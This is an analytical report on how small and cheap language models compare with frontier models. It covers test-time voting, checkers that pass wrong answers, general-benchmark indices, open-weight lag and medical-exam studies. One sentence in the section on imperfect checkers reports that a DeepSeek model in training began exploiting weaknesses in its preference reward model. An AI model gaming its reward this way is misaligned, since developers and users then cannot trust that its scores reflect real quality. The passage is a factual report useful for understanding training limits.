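On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, VibeThinker-3B trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 12 points, or about 24 questions. The smaller model's limited room for facts is surely part of the reason, but some of the shortfall probably comes from specialisation. Its base model was specialised for programming, and its post-training concentrated on mathematics and code. In the figures that Xu and colleagues give, Qwen3.5-4B, a general model only slightly larger, scored 76.2, and a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model scored 81.9, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2. GPQA-Diamond tests reasoning as well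 as recall, so it is an imperfect measure of stored facts.

A common concern with results like these is that test questions may have leaked into the training data. The developers removed training samples that shared word sequences with the tests, but this can miss paraphrases. Testing on new problems is a better safeguard. The developers entered VibeThinker-3B in eight programming contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that training had ended before these contests. The model passed all the hidden tests in 123 of 128 submissions, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

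This makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain its programming results. It is weaker evidence about how the models rank, because the 128 submissions covered only 32 problems, with four attempts at each. Beating Claude Opus 4.6 here also doesn't show that a 3-billion-parameter model can work in a large software project. Its makers did not train it to use tools or to program as an agent, as Raschka notes from the model card. That also makes it awkward to give the model a search engine, the obvious remedy for missing facts.

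VibeThinker-3B showed a more surprising weakness on 80 small logic puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what. A user posted the results on the model's Hugging Face page. It got 54 right (67.5%) on the first try. After retries to fix badly formatted output, and with three unreadable answers counted as right, it reached 85%, about the same as a compressed version of Qwen3.5-4B. One person's informal test is weak evidence, and formatting trouble accounts for some of the errors. But the puzzles need no outside knowledge and have checkable answers, so a model with frontier-level general reasoning should have found them easy. VibeThinker-3B's skill may be more closely tied to the kinds of problem it trained on than its contest results suggest.

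### Longer reasoning and majority voting

A model can also give better answers without any change to its parameters. The simplest way is to let it reason for longer, so that it can break a problem into smaller steps, check its work and start again if an approach fails. Another is majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used. Voting raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%.

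The choice between longer reasoning and voting depends on whether the user is short of tokens or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a 32-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. Longer reasoning used tokens more efficiently, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, because a computer can work on several attempts at once but must generate the tokens of a single solution one after another.

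Voting helps only on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose it gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Sampling more answers then makes the 30% answer more likely to win the vote.

Xu and colleagues tried to improve on plain voting by weighting the votes. VibeThinker-3B solved each problem 32 times, picked out five claims that each solution depended on, and tried to confirm or refute each claim. Each solution's vote was weighted by the share of its claims that passed this check, raised to the fifth power. A solution with all five claims confirmed therefore counted as a full vote, one with four counted as 0.33, and one with three as 0.08. The answer with the largest total was chosen.

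This raised the model's score on HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest, from 89.3 to 95.4, which removed 57% of its errors. On GPQA-Diamond, the score rose only from 70.2 to 72.9, which removed 9%. Both gains required at least 32 times as many tokens, which made the model much more expensive to run.

This contrast bears on why small models fail even with plenty of room to think, a question raised in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026). One possible reason is that they fail to detect when their reasoning is on a bad track. Another is that the next step needs information that more thinking can't recover. More attempts and more checking should help much more with the first problem than with the second. The results fit the view that errors in contest mathematics are often slips the model can catch, while many errors on science questions come from missing knowledge. However, the results cover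 only one model, and some GPQA errors may be misconceptions that the model repeats whenever it checks its work.

### Repeated attempts with a checker

With a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, the right answer no longer has to be the most common one. It only has to turn up once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

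1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so a model that fails four times out of five can look very capable after ten tries. At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is only about 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts, while at p = 0 more attempts don't help at all.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether letting a small model think longer is a good use of computing power. To make the comparison fair, they gave the small model and a large one the same total number of arithmetic operations. The large model had 14 times as many parameters, so the small one could write about 14 tokens for each of the large one's, counting only the computation used to answer. On problems where the small model already had some success, the extra tokens could make it better than the large one.

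A common baseline for using extra computation is to have the model generate a fixed number of answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. Snell and colleagues adapted the method to the difficulty of each problem, and used computation more than four times as efficiently as that baseline.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported larger gains with newer models. With a well-chosen search method, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model beat both OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on those problems and on AIME 2024. The search relied on a process reward model, a second model that scores the steps of a solution as it develops. The best method varied with the answering model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem, so these results apply to a system tuned for mathematics. The "1B" in the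 title also leaves out the scoring model's parameters, which add to the hardware the system needs.

### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Scoring models make mistakes, and so do most practical checkers. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also lets through 10% of the wrong ones. Of 100 attempts by a model with p = 0.2, it accepts all 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

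p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × 0.1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.28 = 71%

More attempts can't raise this figure, only the chance that the checker accepts an answer. After ten attempts, the user has a right answer 69% of the time, a wrong answer that passed the check 28%, and no answer 4%. A larger model that is right 75% of the time on its first try beats the smaller one, however many attempts the smaller one makes. To reach 95%, the smaller model would need a checker that passes only about 1.3% of wrong answers.

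The same checker also helps a weaker model less. At p = 0.05, only 34% of accepted answers are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They used short Python tasks that come with a few tests each, and generated at least 200 solutions per task with each model. They then ran a far more thorough set of tests on the solutions that had passed. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

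The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, even with unlimited retries.

More attempts can even make results worse. Easy tasks get a right solution within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues counted a right program as a gain of 1 and a faulty one as a loss of some multiple of that. With a loss of 4, all four models they plotted did best with five or fewer attempts, even if computing cost nothing. In the example above, an accepted answer would be worth an average of 0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 4, or −0.45, so the user would be better off not using the small model.

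These experiments used 2024 models and human-written tests, and the exact limits will have changed since. Newer models still have a limit, because it follows from the arithmetic. VibeThinker-3B's weighted voting is consistent with this. An imperfect checker can raise a model's accuracy a lot, from 20% to 71% in the example, and still leave it less accurate than a stronger model.

The arithmetic also helps explain why distillation from a strong teacher works so well. If a teacher is right 80% of the time and the filter passes every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones, 98% of the training set is correct. If a small model that is right 20% of the time generated its own training data with the same filter, only 71% would be correct. Stroebl and colleagues similarly expect weak models with imperfect checkers to produce data too poor to train competitive reasoning models.

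In these experiments, small models matched much larger ones only on problems whose answers a program could check. The experiments can show parity on trained skills of that kind but not in general, because a diagnosis or a contract review seldom comes with a quick and reliable check, either for training or for picking the best of ten attempts. DeepSeek faced this problem with ordinary requests such as writing, where the reward had to come from a model of human preferences. Guo and colleagues used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because with more steps the model being trained began to exploit weaknesses in the preference model.

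## Scores on general benchmarks

VibeThinker-3B matched a model 224 times its size on contest mathematics, the task its developers had trained it for. A general benchmark is harder because it tests every model on many kinds of task under the same rules. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the best cheap closed models of late 2026 score a little over half as high as the leader, and the best laptop-sized models score less than a third as high.

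### What the index contains

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October. It gives four areas equal weight.

| Area | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

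Terminal-Bench-Science, which is new to the index, has 70 research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer. The model gets credit for a task only if its result passes every check. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, selected from an older test, Humanity's Last Exam. Tests making up 60% of the index have hidden questions or answers, which makes them harder for developers to train on.

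The index favours tasks that strong models still fail. CritPt v2, for instance, began with 70 research-level physics problems, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. On the other 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. If both models could solve all 30 excluded problems, the gap on the full set would be 15 points instead of 27. A gap on this index is therefore probably wider than the gap on a random sample of people's actual work.

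### Where the models stand

The table gives scores on version 5, mostly at each model's highest effort setting.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed, frontier | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed, frontier | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight, very large | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | closed | 44 |
| Muse Ember | closed, cheap | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed, cheap | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 33 |
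| GPT-6 Luna | closed, cheap | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | open-weight, 26 billion parameters | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open-weight, 27 billion parameters | 20 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | open-weight, 15 billion parameters | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | open-weight, 30 billion parameters | 6 |

The top score, reported in Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, comes from more than one model. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable, another Anthropic model answers it. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, in September and found that these substitutes wrote about 4% of the output, too little to affect the ranking much.

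Kimi K3.1 Pro became the best open-weight model in early November, when Moonshot released its weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Before that, the best downloadable models scored 32, below both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember. A company can now run its own model that is better than the cheap closed ones, but only if it has a data centre's worth of hardware.

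Size is a poor guide to how small models rank. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, nearly twice as high as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is twice as large. It gives Nanbeige4.3-33B and Inkling 2 Mini the same score, 20, although Nanbeige4.3-33B has a quarter more parameters and about six times as many active ones.

All the scores in the table come from version 5 or its minor revision, 5.0.1. The revision seems to have changed scores little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moved from 32 to 33, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at 36. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 66 in September comes from an older version of the benchmark, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2, which scored 65, is worse.

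### Where the gap is wide and where it closes

An average over nine tests hides large differences between them. The next table compares the best score at the launch of version 5 with the scores of three cheaper models. AA-Briefcase scores are relative ratings, and the others are percentages. A dash means that Artificial Analysis did not give the score in its launch articles for these models.

| Test | Best score | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Muse Ember |
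|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 63 (GPT-6 Astra) | 34 | 20 | – |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 37 | – | – |
| CritPt v2 | 72 (GPT-6 Astra) | 45 | – | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 28 or less | 34.9 | 27.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 67 | 32.8 | 40.9 |
| GDP.pdf | 33 (Muse Wonder Full) | – | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 78 (Gemini 4 Argon) | – | – | 68.1 |
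| AA-Briefcase | 1812 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | – | 1574 | 1521 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 12 points on the whole index. More than half of that gap comes from two tests that make up a quarter of the index. Kimi trails by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Opus scores 59%, and by 31 points on HLE-Diamond. The first test has a weight of 15% and the second 10%, so they contribute 3.75 and 3.1 points to the gap.

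Terminal-Bench-Science is close to what most people would call analysis, and cheap and open models do badly on it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 13%, and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried score below 10%. The marking magnifies differences between models because one failed check fails the whole task. If a task had 20 steps that all had to succeed, GPT-6 Astra's score of 63% would correspond to 97.7% accuracy per step, and Claude Haiku 5.5's 20% to 92.3%. A difference of about five points per step would therefore produce a 43-point difference in finished work, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. The gap still matters, because a research analysis with one serious error in the middle is often worthless.

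On HLE-Diamond, even the largest models score lower on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions right, and GPT-6 Astra gets 78% and 50%. Small models' scores on the two types of question would be a good test of the claim that reasoning compresses better than knowledge.

AutomationBench-AA is the clearest case of a cheap model matching frontier models. Muse Ember scores 68.1%, level with both Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Progress on this test has been fast. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, from July, scores 5%, and its successor, from early November, scores 46%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Such a fast rise suggests that scores depend on a skill that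 models can learn from the right training rather than on a large store of knowledge. But the test makes up only 5% of the overall score, so parity here adds little to Muse Ember's total.

The coding tests fall in between. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets three-quarters of the leader's score on FrontierCode 2.0 but only half on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Muse Ember, which the index ranks equal to Haiku, scores higher than Haiku on Terminal-Bench but lower on FrontierCode, so anyone choosing between the two for programming should try both on their own code.

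AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, in which the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. By the standard formula, evaluators would prefer Muse Ember's office work to Claude Sonnet 5.5's in about one comparison in six, and Claude Haiku 5.5's to Sonnet's in about one in five. Both models clearly lose to Sonnet, but an evaluator can prefer one report to another when both are good enough to use.

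### Knowing and guessing

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports two main figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Together they give the share of all questions that a model gets wrong:

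wrong answers = hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy)

Muse Ember's accuracy is 21.1% and its hallucination rate is 17.4%, so it answers about 14% of all questions wrongly (0.174 × 78.9%). The table shows the same calculation for three other models. The last column leaves out questions that a model declined or answered only in part.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
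| Muse Ember | 21% | 14% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35% | 23% | 60% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 34% | 18% | 66% |
| Inkling-Small | 32% | 41% | 44% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 has much higher accuracy than Muse Ember, but Artificial Analysis attributes most of Muse Ember's low accuracy to its declining 64% of the questions. When the two models do answer, they are right equally often. Muse Ember probably still has less factual knowledge, because a model that answers only the questions it is likely to get right should be right more often than one that answers more freely, and Muse Ember isn't. It could instead be worse at identifying which of its answers are reliable.

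Accuracy rose by only two points between the July and November Inkling models, but the hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27% because the newer model guesses less, attempting 53% of questions instead of 77%. This is a real improvement for the rural clinic, since a doctor can look up an answer the model declines to give but may not notice a confident wrong one.

A model's overall score is a poor guide to how much it knows. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scores 31 on the index, five points less than Muse Ember, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience is 50.5%, more than twice Muse Ember's. Accuracy contributes 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%, so a model that declined every factual question would presumably still get five points. Five points make little difference when comparing scores of 58 and 65, but they equal a quarter of Qwen3.8 27B's score and nearly all of Muse Glimmer's.

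Artificial Analysis also combines right and wrong answers into a single AA-Omniscience score, which is negative when a model gives more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scores −2 and Qwen3.8 27B scores −6. MiniCPM5 is the smaller of the two laptop models and scores higher, but a model can get a higher score by guessing less as well as by knowing more. Neither laptop model is a safe source of facts without a search engine.

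Thinking Machines Lab ran an experiment that separates knowledge from computation more directly. It built a research version of Inkling 2 Mini that can vary the number of passes through its repeated layers. More passes improved its scores on tests that require following information through a long text, but not on AA-Omniscience or three other tests of knowledge. Because the extra passes add computation but no parameters, this is good evidence that more computation can't replace missing facts. The lab's remedy is to let the model search for them. Inkling 2 Mini leads open-weight models of similar size on two tests of web research. This shows that it searches well for a small model, but not that searching makes it as well informed as a large one.

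### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Because index versions keep changing, many researchers prefer to express the gap as a time lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it in days using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one continuous scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September. Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, so its lag was 64 days at release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

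Both figures are correct. The lag at release measures how quickly open developers catch up. The lag today is more useful to someone choosing a model because it is the age of the best closed model that a free download can match.

In Raschka's other figures, the lag varies widely by model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Earlier flagship releases were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of four months for the leading open-weight models since January 2026. It used its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. An average over several months is usually longer than the lag of a single very good model on the day of its release, so the two estimates conflict less than they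 seem to.

A short lag can also mean a wide gap in ability, because frontier scores rise in jumps and a lag in days doesn't show how big the last jump was. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. On the Progress Index, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points and Kimi leads Amazon Ergo by only 14, though the lags are similar, at 93 and 84 days.

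In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide recent history into three eras, each with its own tests. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of a new kind. OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, kept its lead for 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The firm concludes that the catching-up time halves with each era, but this conclusion rests on three data points and a favourable choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models needed 6 months to pass it, which is a much smaller improvement on o1-preview's 8.5 months.

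All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Companies finish training earlier, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the gap was 218 days for GPT-4. The lag behind the leading companies' internal models is therefore longer than any of the published figures, although a clinic or a small firm can't use a model before it goes on sale.

Open-weight models are further behind on more specialised tests. In Epoch AI's benchmark on assembling IKEA furniture, models reason about 60 photographs of half-built pieces. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on this benchmark and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. This may be because developers concentrate on the tests that customers look at, and few customers check furniture assembly. Or open-weight developers may have put less work into images than into text and code. In either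 case, the lag on popular benchmarks would understate the lag on unusual work.

### Models that fit on one consumer card

The lags described so far are for models that need a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. That estimate is more than a year old and predates the agent tests that dominate current benchmarks.

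Epoch AI's published ECI scores allow a newer rough estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a 24 GB card. It scores 144.9, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 and 146.9 for its o4-mini, both released in April 2025. The small model therefore reached their approximate level about ten months later.

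This figure could easily be off by several months. Epoch AI gives a range of 141.0 to 151.4 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The lag would be about 13 months at the bottom of that range, where the model matches o3-mini from January 2025, and no more than a few months at the top. The score is for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to 4 bits may do slightly worse.

A lag of ten months is shorter than the gap between 20 and 65 on the Intelligence Index might suggest. Both results could hold if frontier models improved a great deal in 2026 on the long tasks that version 5 emphasises. Alternatively, small models may have kept up on older, shorter tests while falling further behind on newer ones. Running the frontier models of early 2026 on version 5 would help show which explanation is right. If they score around 20, the lag is under a year for demanding work too.

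### Leaked questions and tuning to tests

A model's benchmark score can rise without the model becoming more useful. Test questions can leak into its training data (contamination), or developers can train it on practice tasks that closely resemble a public test (tuning). Cloutier and colleagues warn that tuning can easily raise scores on public benchmarks. They report that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

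The change of index version in October is close to an experiment, because the models themselves did not change. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model a score of 55 on version 4.3.2. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 at the same time. Four days later version 5 appeared, with most of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are hidden. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

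Some of the individual results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro may have been tuned for the kind of programming task in Terminal-Bench 4.0. It has the top score on that test, which was already in the previous version of the index. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test released after the model, it scores at most 28%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Other results don't fit that explanation well. If Kimi's earlier score had depended on leaked questions, Kimi should also do well on HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from one of the best-known benchmarks of 2025. But it trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points there, its largest gap with that model. Inkling 2 Small shows the opposite pattern to Kimi in coding. It beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort on the private FrontierCode 2.0, by 25% to 11%, but loses to it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 13% to 30%. Not every closed model kept its score either,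 since Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 53 to 50.

The tasks also changed. Version 5 dropped three tests and gave 30% of its weight to two new ones, and Terminal-Bench-Science alone accounts for nearly 4 of Kimi's 12 missing points. Longer and harder tasks would widen the gap even if no model had been tuned to a test. They probably explain more of the change than tuning does, although the scores don't cleanly separate the two effects. Either way, the smaller gap on the old version was a poor predictor of how the models would do on unfamiliar, difficult work.

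All the models in the October comparison existed before version 5 did, so no developer could have tailored them to its new tests. Later comparisons will lack this advantage. Claude Fable 5.2, Muse Ember and Inkling 2 Mini came out in the following weeks, and developers releasing models in 2027 will have had months to prepare.

### Everyday work

Defenders of cheap models can reply that hardly anyone needs research-level physics, and that a model which fails Terminal-Bench-Science may still handle nearly all ordinary office work. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. The two models are seven points apart on the index, a gap nearly as large as the one between Muse Ember and Muse Wonder.

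That is one experienced user's impression of two frontier models, so it can't show that a laptop model 45 points behind the leader is good enough for most purposes. The reply is more convincing for the cheap closed models. Muse Ember matches two much more expensive models on AutomationBench-AA and scores one point higher overall than Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort. People who use a frontier model at low effort for quick jobs would, on average, lose little by switching to Muse Ember. They would lose more if those jobs depend on facts the model has to recall, because Muse Ember declines most such questions and gets about two in five of the rest wrong.

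## Comparisons in medicine, law, finance and other professions

General benchmarks barely cover clinical or legal work, so researchers have tested small and cheap models against large and expensive ones on the same professional questions. The performance gap varies more by type of task than by profession. Small models can match or beat large ones at classifying texts and extracting facts from documents. The best small models trail by only a few points on multiple-choice medical exams, but small and cheap models often fall much further behind when they have to weigh up a case or read a diagram.

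### Medical exam questions

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026 on 3,076 questions from four public sets. MedQA-USMLE has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each about one patient. MedMCQA has 1,000 single-fact questions from Indian entrance exams. For PubMedQA, the models read the abstracts of 500 published studies and judge whether each one answers its research question with yes, no or maybe. MedBullets has 303 cases written for exam preparation.

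The main comparison pairs a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, and the larger one led by 8.7 points on average. Models are classed as smaller or larger only relative to the other model in their pair. DeepSeek V4 Flash is the smaller of its pair, but its 284 billion parameters would take up 142 GB at 4 bits each and need at least six consumer graphics cards. Google's larger model, MedGemma 27B, is specialised in medicine and fits on one card. The widest gap, 18.7 points, is between Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024 and a Llama model released nine months later, so it partly reflects progress over time. Without that pair, the average lead is 6.7 points.

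Sorting the models by absolute size gives a clearer answer. The last seven rows of the table show models with up to 40 billion parameters. The accuracy columns leave out PubMedQA, whose answers are always yes, no or maybe. The cost column covers all four sets, with answer choices shown.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with choices | Accuracy without choices | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
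| GPT-5.6 Luna | undisclosed | 89.8% | 65.9% | $3.29 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | undisclosed | 89.6% | 60.7% | $2.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 88.9% | 60.0% | $2.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 88.6% | 58.9% | $0.32 |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 86.1% | 48.5% | $7.69 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 billion | 85.0% | 54.8% | – |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 83.3% | 46.5% | $1.09 |
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 78.8% | 38.8% | $3.26 |
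| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 77.4% | 49.9% | $0.20 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 72.6% | 41.2% | $0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 62.8% | 30.1% | $0.08 |

When the answer choices are shown, MedGemma 27B trails the leading model by less than four points. On the US licensing questions, MedGemma 27B and both small Qwen models got about 92% right, compared with 87% for human experts in earlier research and 94.7% for the best models. Experts are ahead on MedMCQA, scoring 90%, compared with 83.8% for the best models and 79.7% for MedGemma 27B. Experts average 86.5% across the three question sets that have a human baseline, and none of the seven small models reaches that.

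The gap also depends on how much information the question supplies. Qwen 3.5 9B trails Qwen 3.7 Plus by 0.8 points on PubMedQA, where the model can read the abstract, and by 9.7 on MedMCQA, where it has to recall a fact. This fits the theory that small models lack facts more than reasoning ability. But it also trails by 10.6 points on the MedBullets cases, so harder reasoning may matter as much as recall. PubMedQA also separates models poorly, since the best score in 2026 barely exceeds GPT-4's from 2023.

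None of the fourteen was a frontier model. OpenAI's entry, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a cheap model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was no longer OpenAI's best by November. The gap to frontier models is therefore probably somewhat larger than the results show, though not by much, because these questions are easy for strong models.

### Removing the answer choices

Because patients don't come with four answer options, Nananukul and Kejriwal asked the same questions without the choices and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, grade the free-text answers against the key. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the grades agreed with 49. Average accuracy for the twelve models in the main comparison fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

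Without answer choices, the best small model was 11 points behind the leader instead of four. GPT-OSS 20B trailed MedGemma 27B by almost nine points with choices but beat it by more than one point without them, so a hospital that picked a small model by its multiple-choice score could easily pick the wrong one.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that much of a multiple-choice score measures skill at using the choices. That surely explains part of the drop in accuracy when the choices are removed, but there are other causes. Some questions make little sense without their choices, such as one that asks which statement about a particular tooth is true. The models also used far fewer tokens without choices. MedGemma 27B averaged about 1,600 tokens per question with choices and about 180 without them, counting both the prompt and the answer, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning. Token use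 fell by around 90% for the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B, which also lost the most accuracy, and by less than 80% for the rest. The medical models may therefore depend less on seeing the choices than their scores suggest, and more on being made to reason.

The wider gap between small and large models also calls for caution, because scores near 90% leave little room for a gap, and the widening disappears when the researchers compare the odds of a right answer instead of percentages. Still, 11 more wrong answers per hundred would matter to a clinic. The study has no human baseline for questions without answer choices, so it is unknown how far doctors' scores would fall.

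### Whether the models had seen the questions

All four question sets are public, so the models could have been trained on them. To test for this, the researchers showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus recreated 26.8% of the questions closely enough to count, and Llama 3.1 8B recreated 9.3%. Models were more accurate on the questions they could recreate, by 7 points when they were shown the answer choices and by 14.5 points when they were not.

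Further checks suggest that the models had not memorised the questions, although this result looks like memorisation. Two automated reviewers, both runs of Claude Opus 5.5, read 120 of the successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could be inferred from the answer choices and textbook knowledge. Neither found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In another test, models had to complete a question from its first half. Naming the question set should help a model that has memorised it, but near-verbatim completions were rare either way, at 10 in 2,160 with the name and 4 without.

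Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the larger models' lead either. On questions that only the larger model in a pair got right, its reconstruction rate was 6.5 points below its usual rate. These tests would not detect subtler exposure, such as a textbook discussion of the same case.

### What a correct medical answer costs

Among the highest-scoring models, DeepSeek V4 Flash gives the best value. It costs a tenth as much per correct answer as GPT-5.6 Luna and scores one point lower across all four sets. This helps hospitals that can send their questions to an outside company. But the model is far from small, so it is of little use to a hospital that must keep patient data on its own modest hardware.

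Some small models cost more per correct answer than a much larger one. Qwen 3.5 9B cost more than three times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has about thirty times as many parameters, because the small model used about 5,700 tokens per question. MedGemma 27B was the most expensive, though it ran through a different provider whose prices may be unusual. Only GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B were cheaper than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and they were 10 and 22 points less accurate, respectively. At these hosted prices, choosing DeepSeek V4 Flash over GPT-5.6 Luna saves about 0.3 cents per correct answer, which a single harmful mistake could easily outweigh.

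### Treatment decisions in oncology and dentistry

Doctors often have to notice that information is missing, whereas exam questions supply everything needed to answer them. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill in cancer care, using 1,586 decision points from US treatment guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. A fixed program scored the answers, and two oncologists agreed with 93% of the verdicts they checked.

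Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the nine models tested. It got 37.2% of the guideline decisions right, and running it on the whole test cost $20.68. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, got 32.2% right for $2.07, about a tenth of the cost, and its successor GLM-5.1 got 32.5% for $3.73. These three models form the cost-accuracy frontier. GPT-5.5 cost the most, $38.60, and got only 30.2% right.

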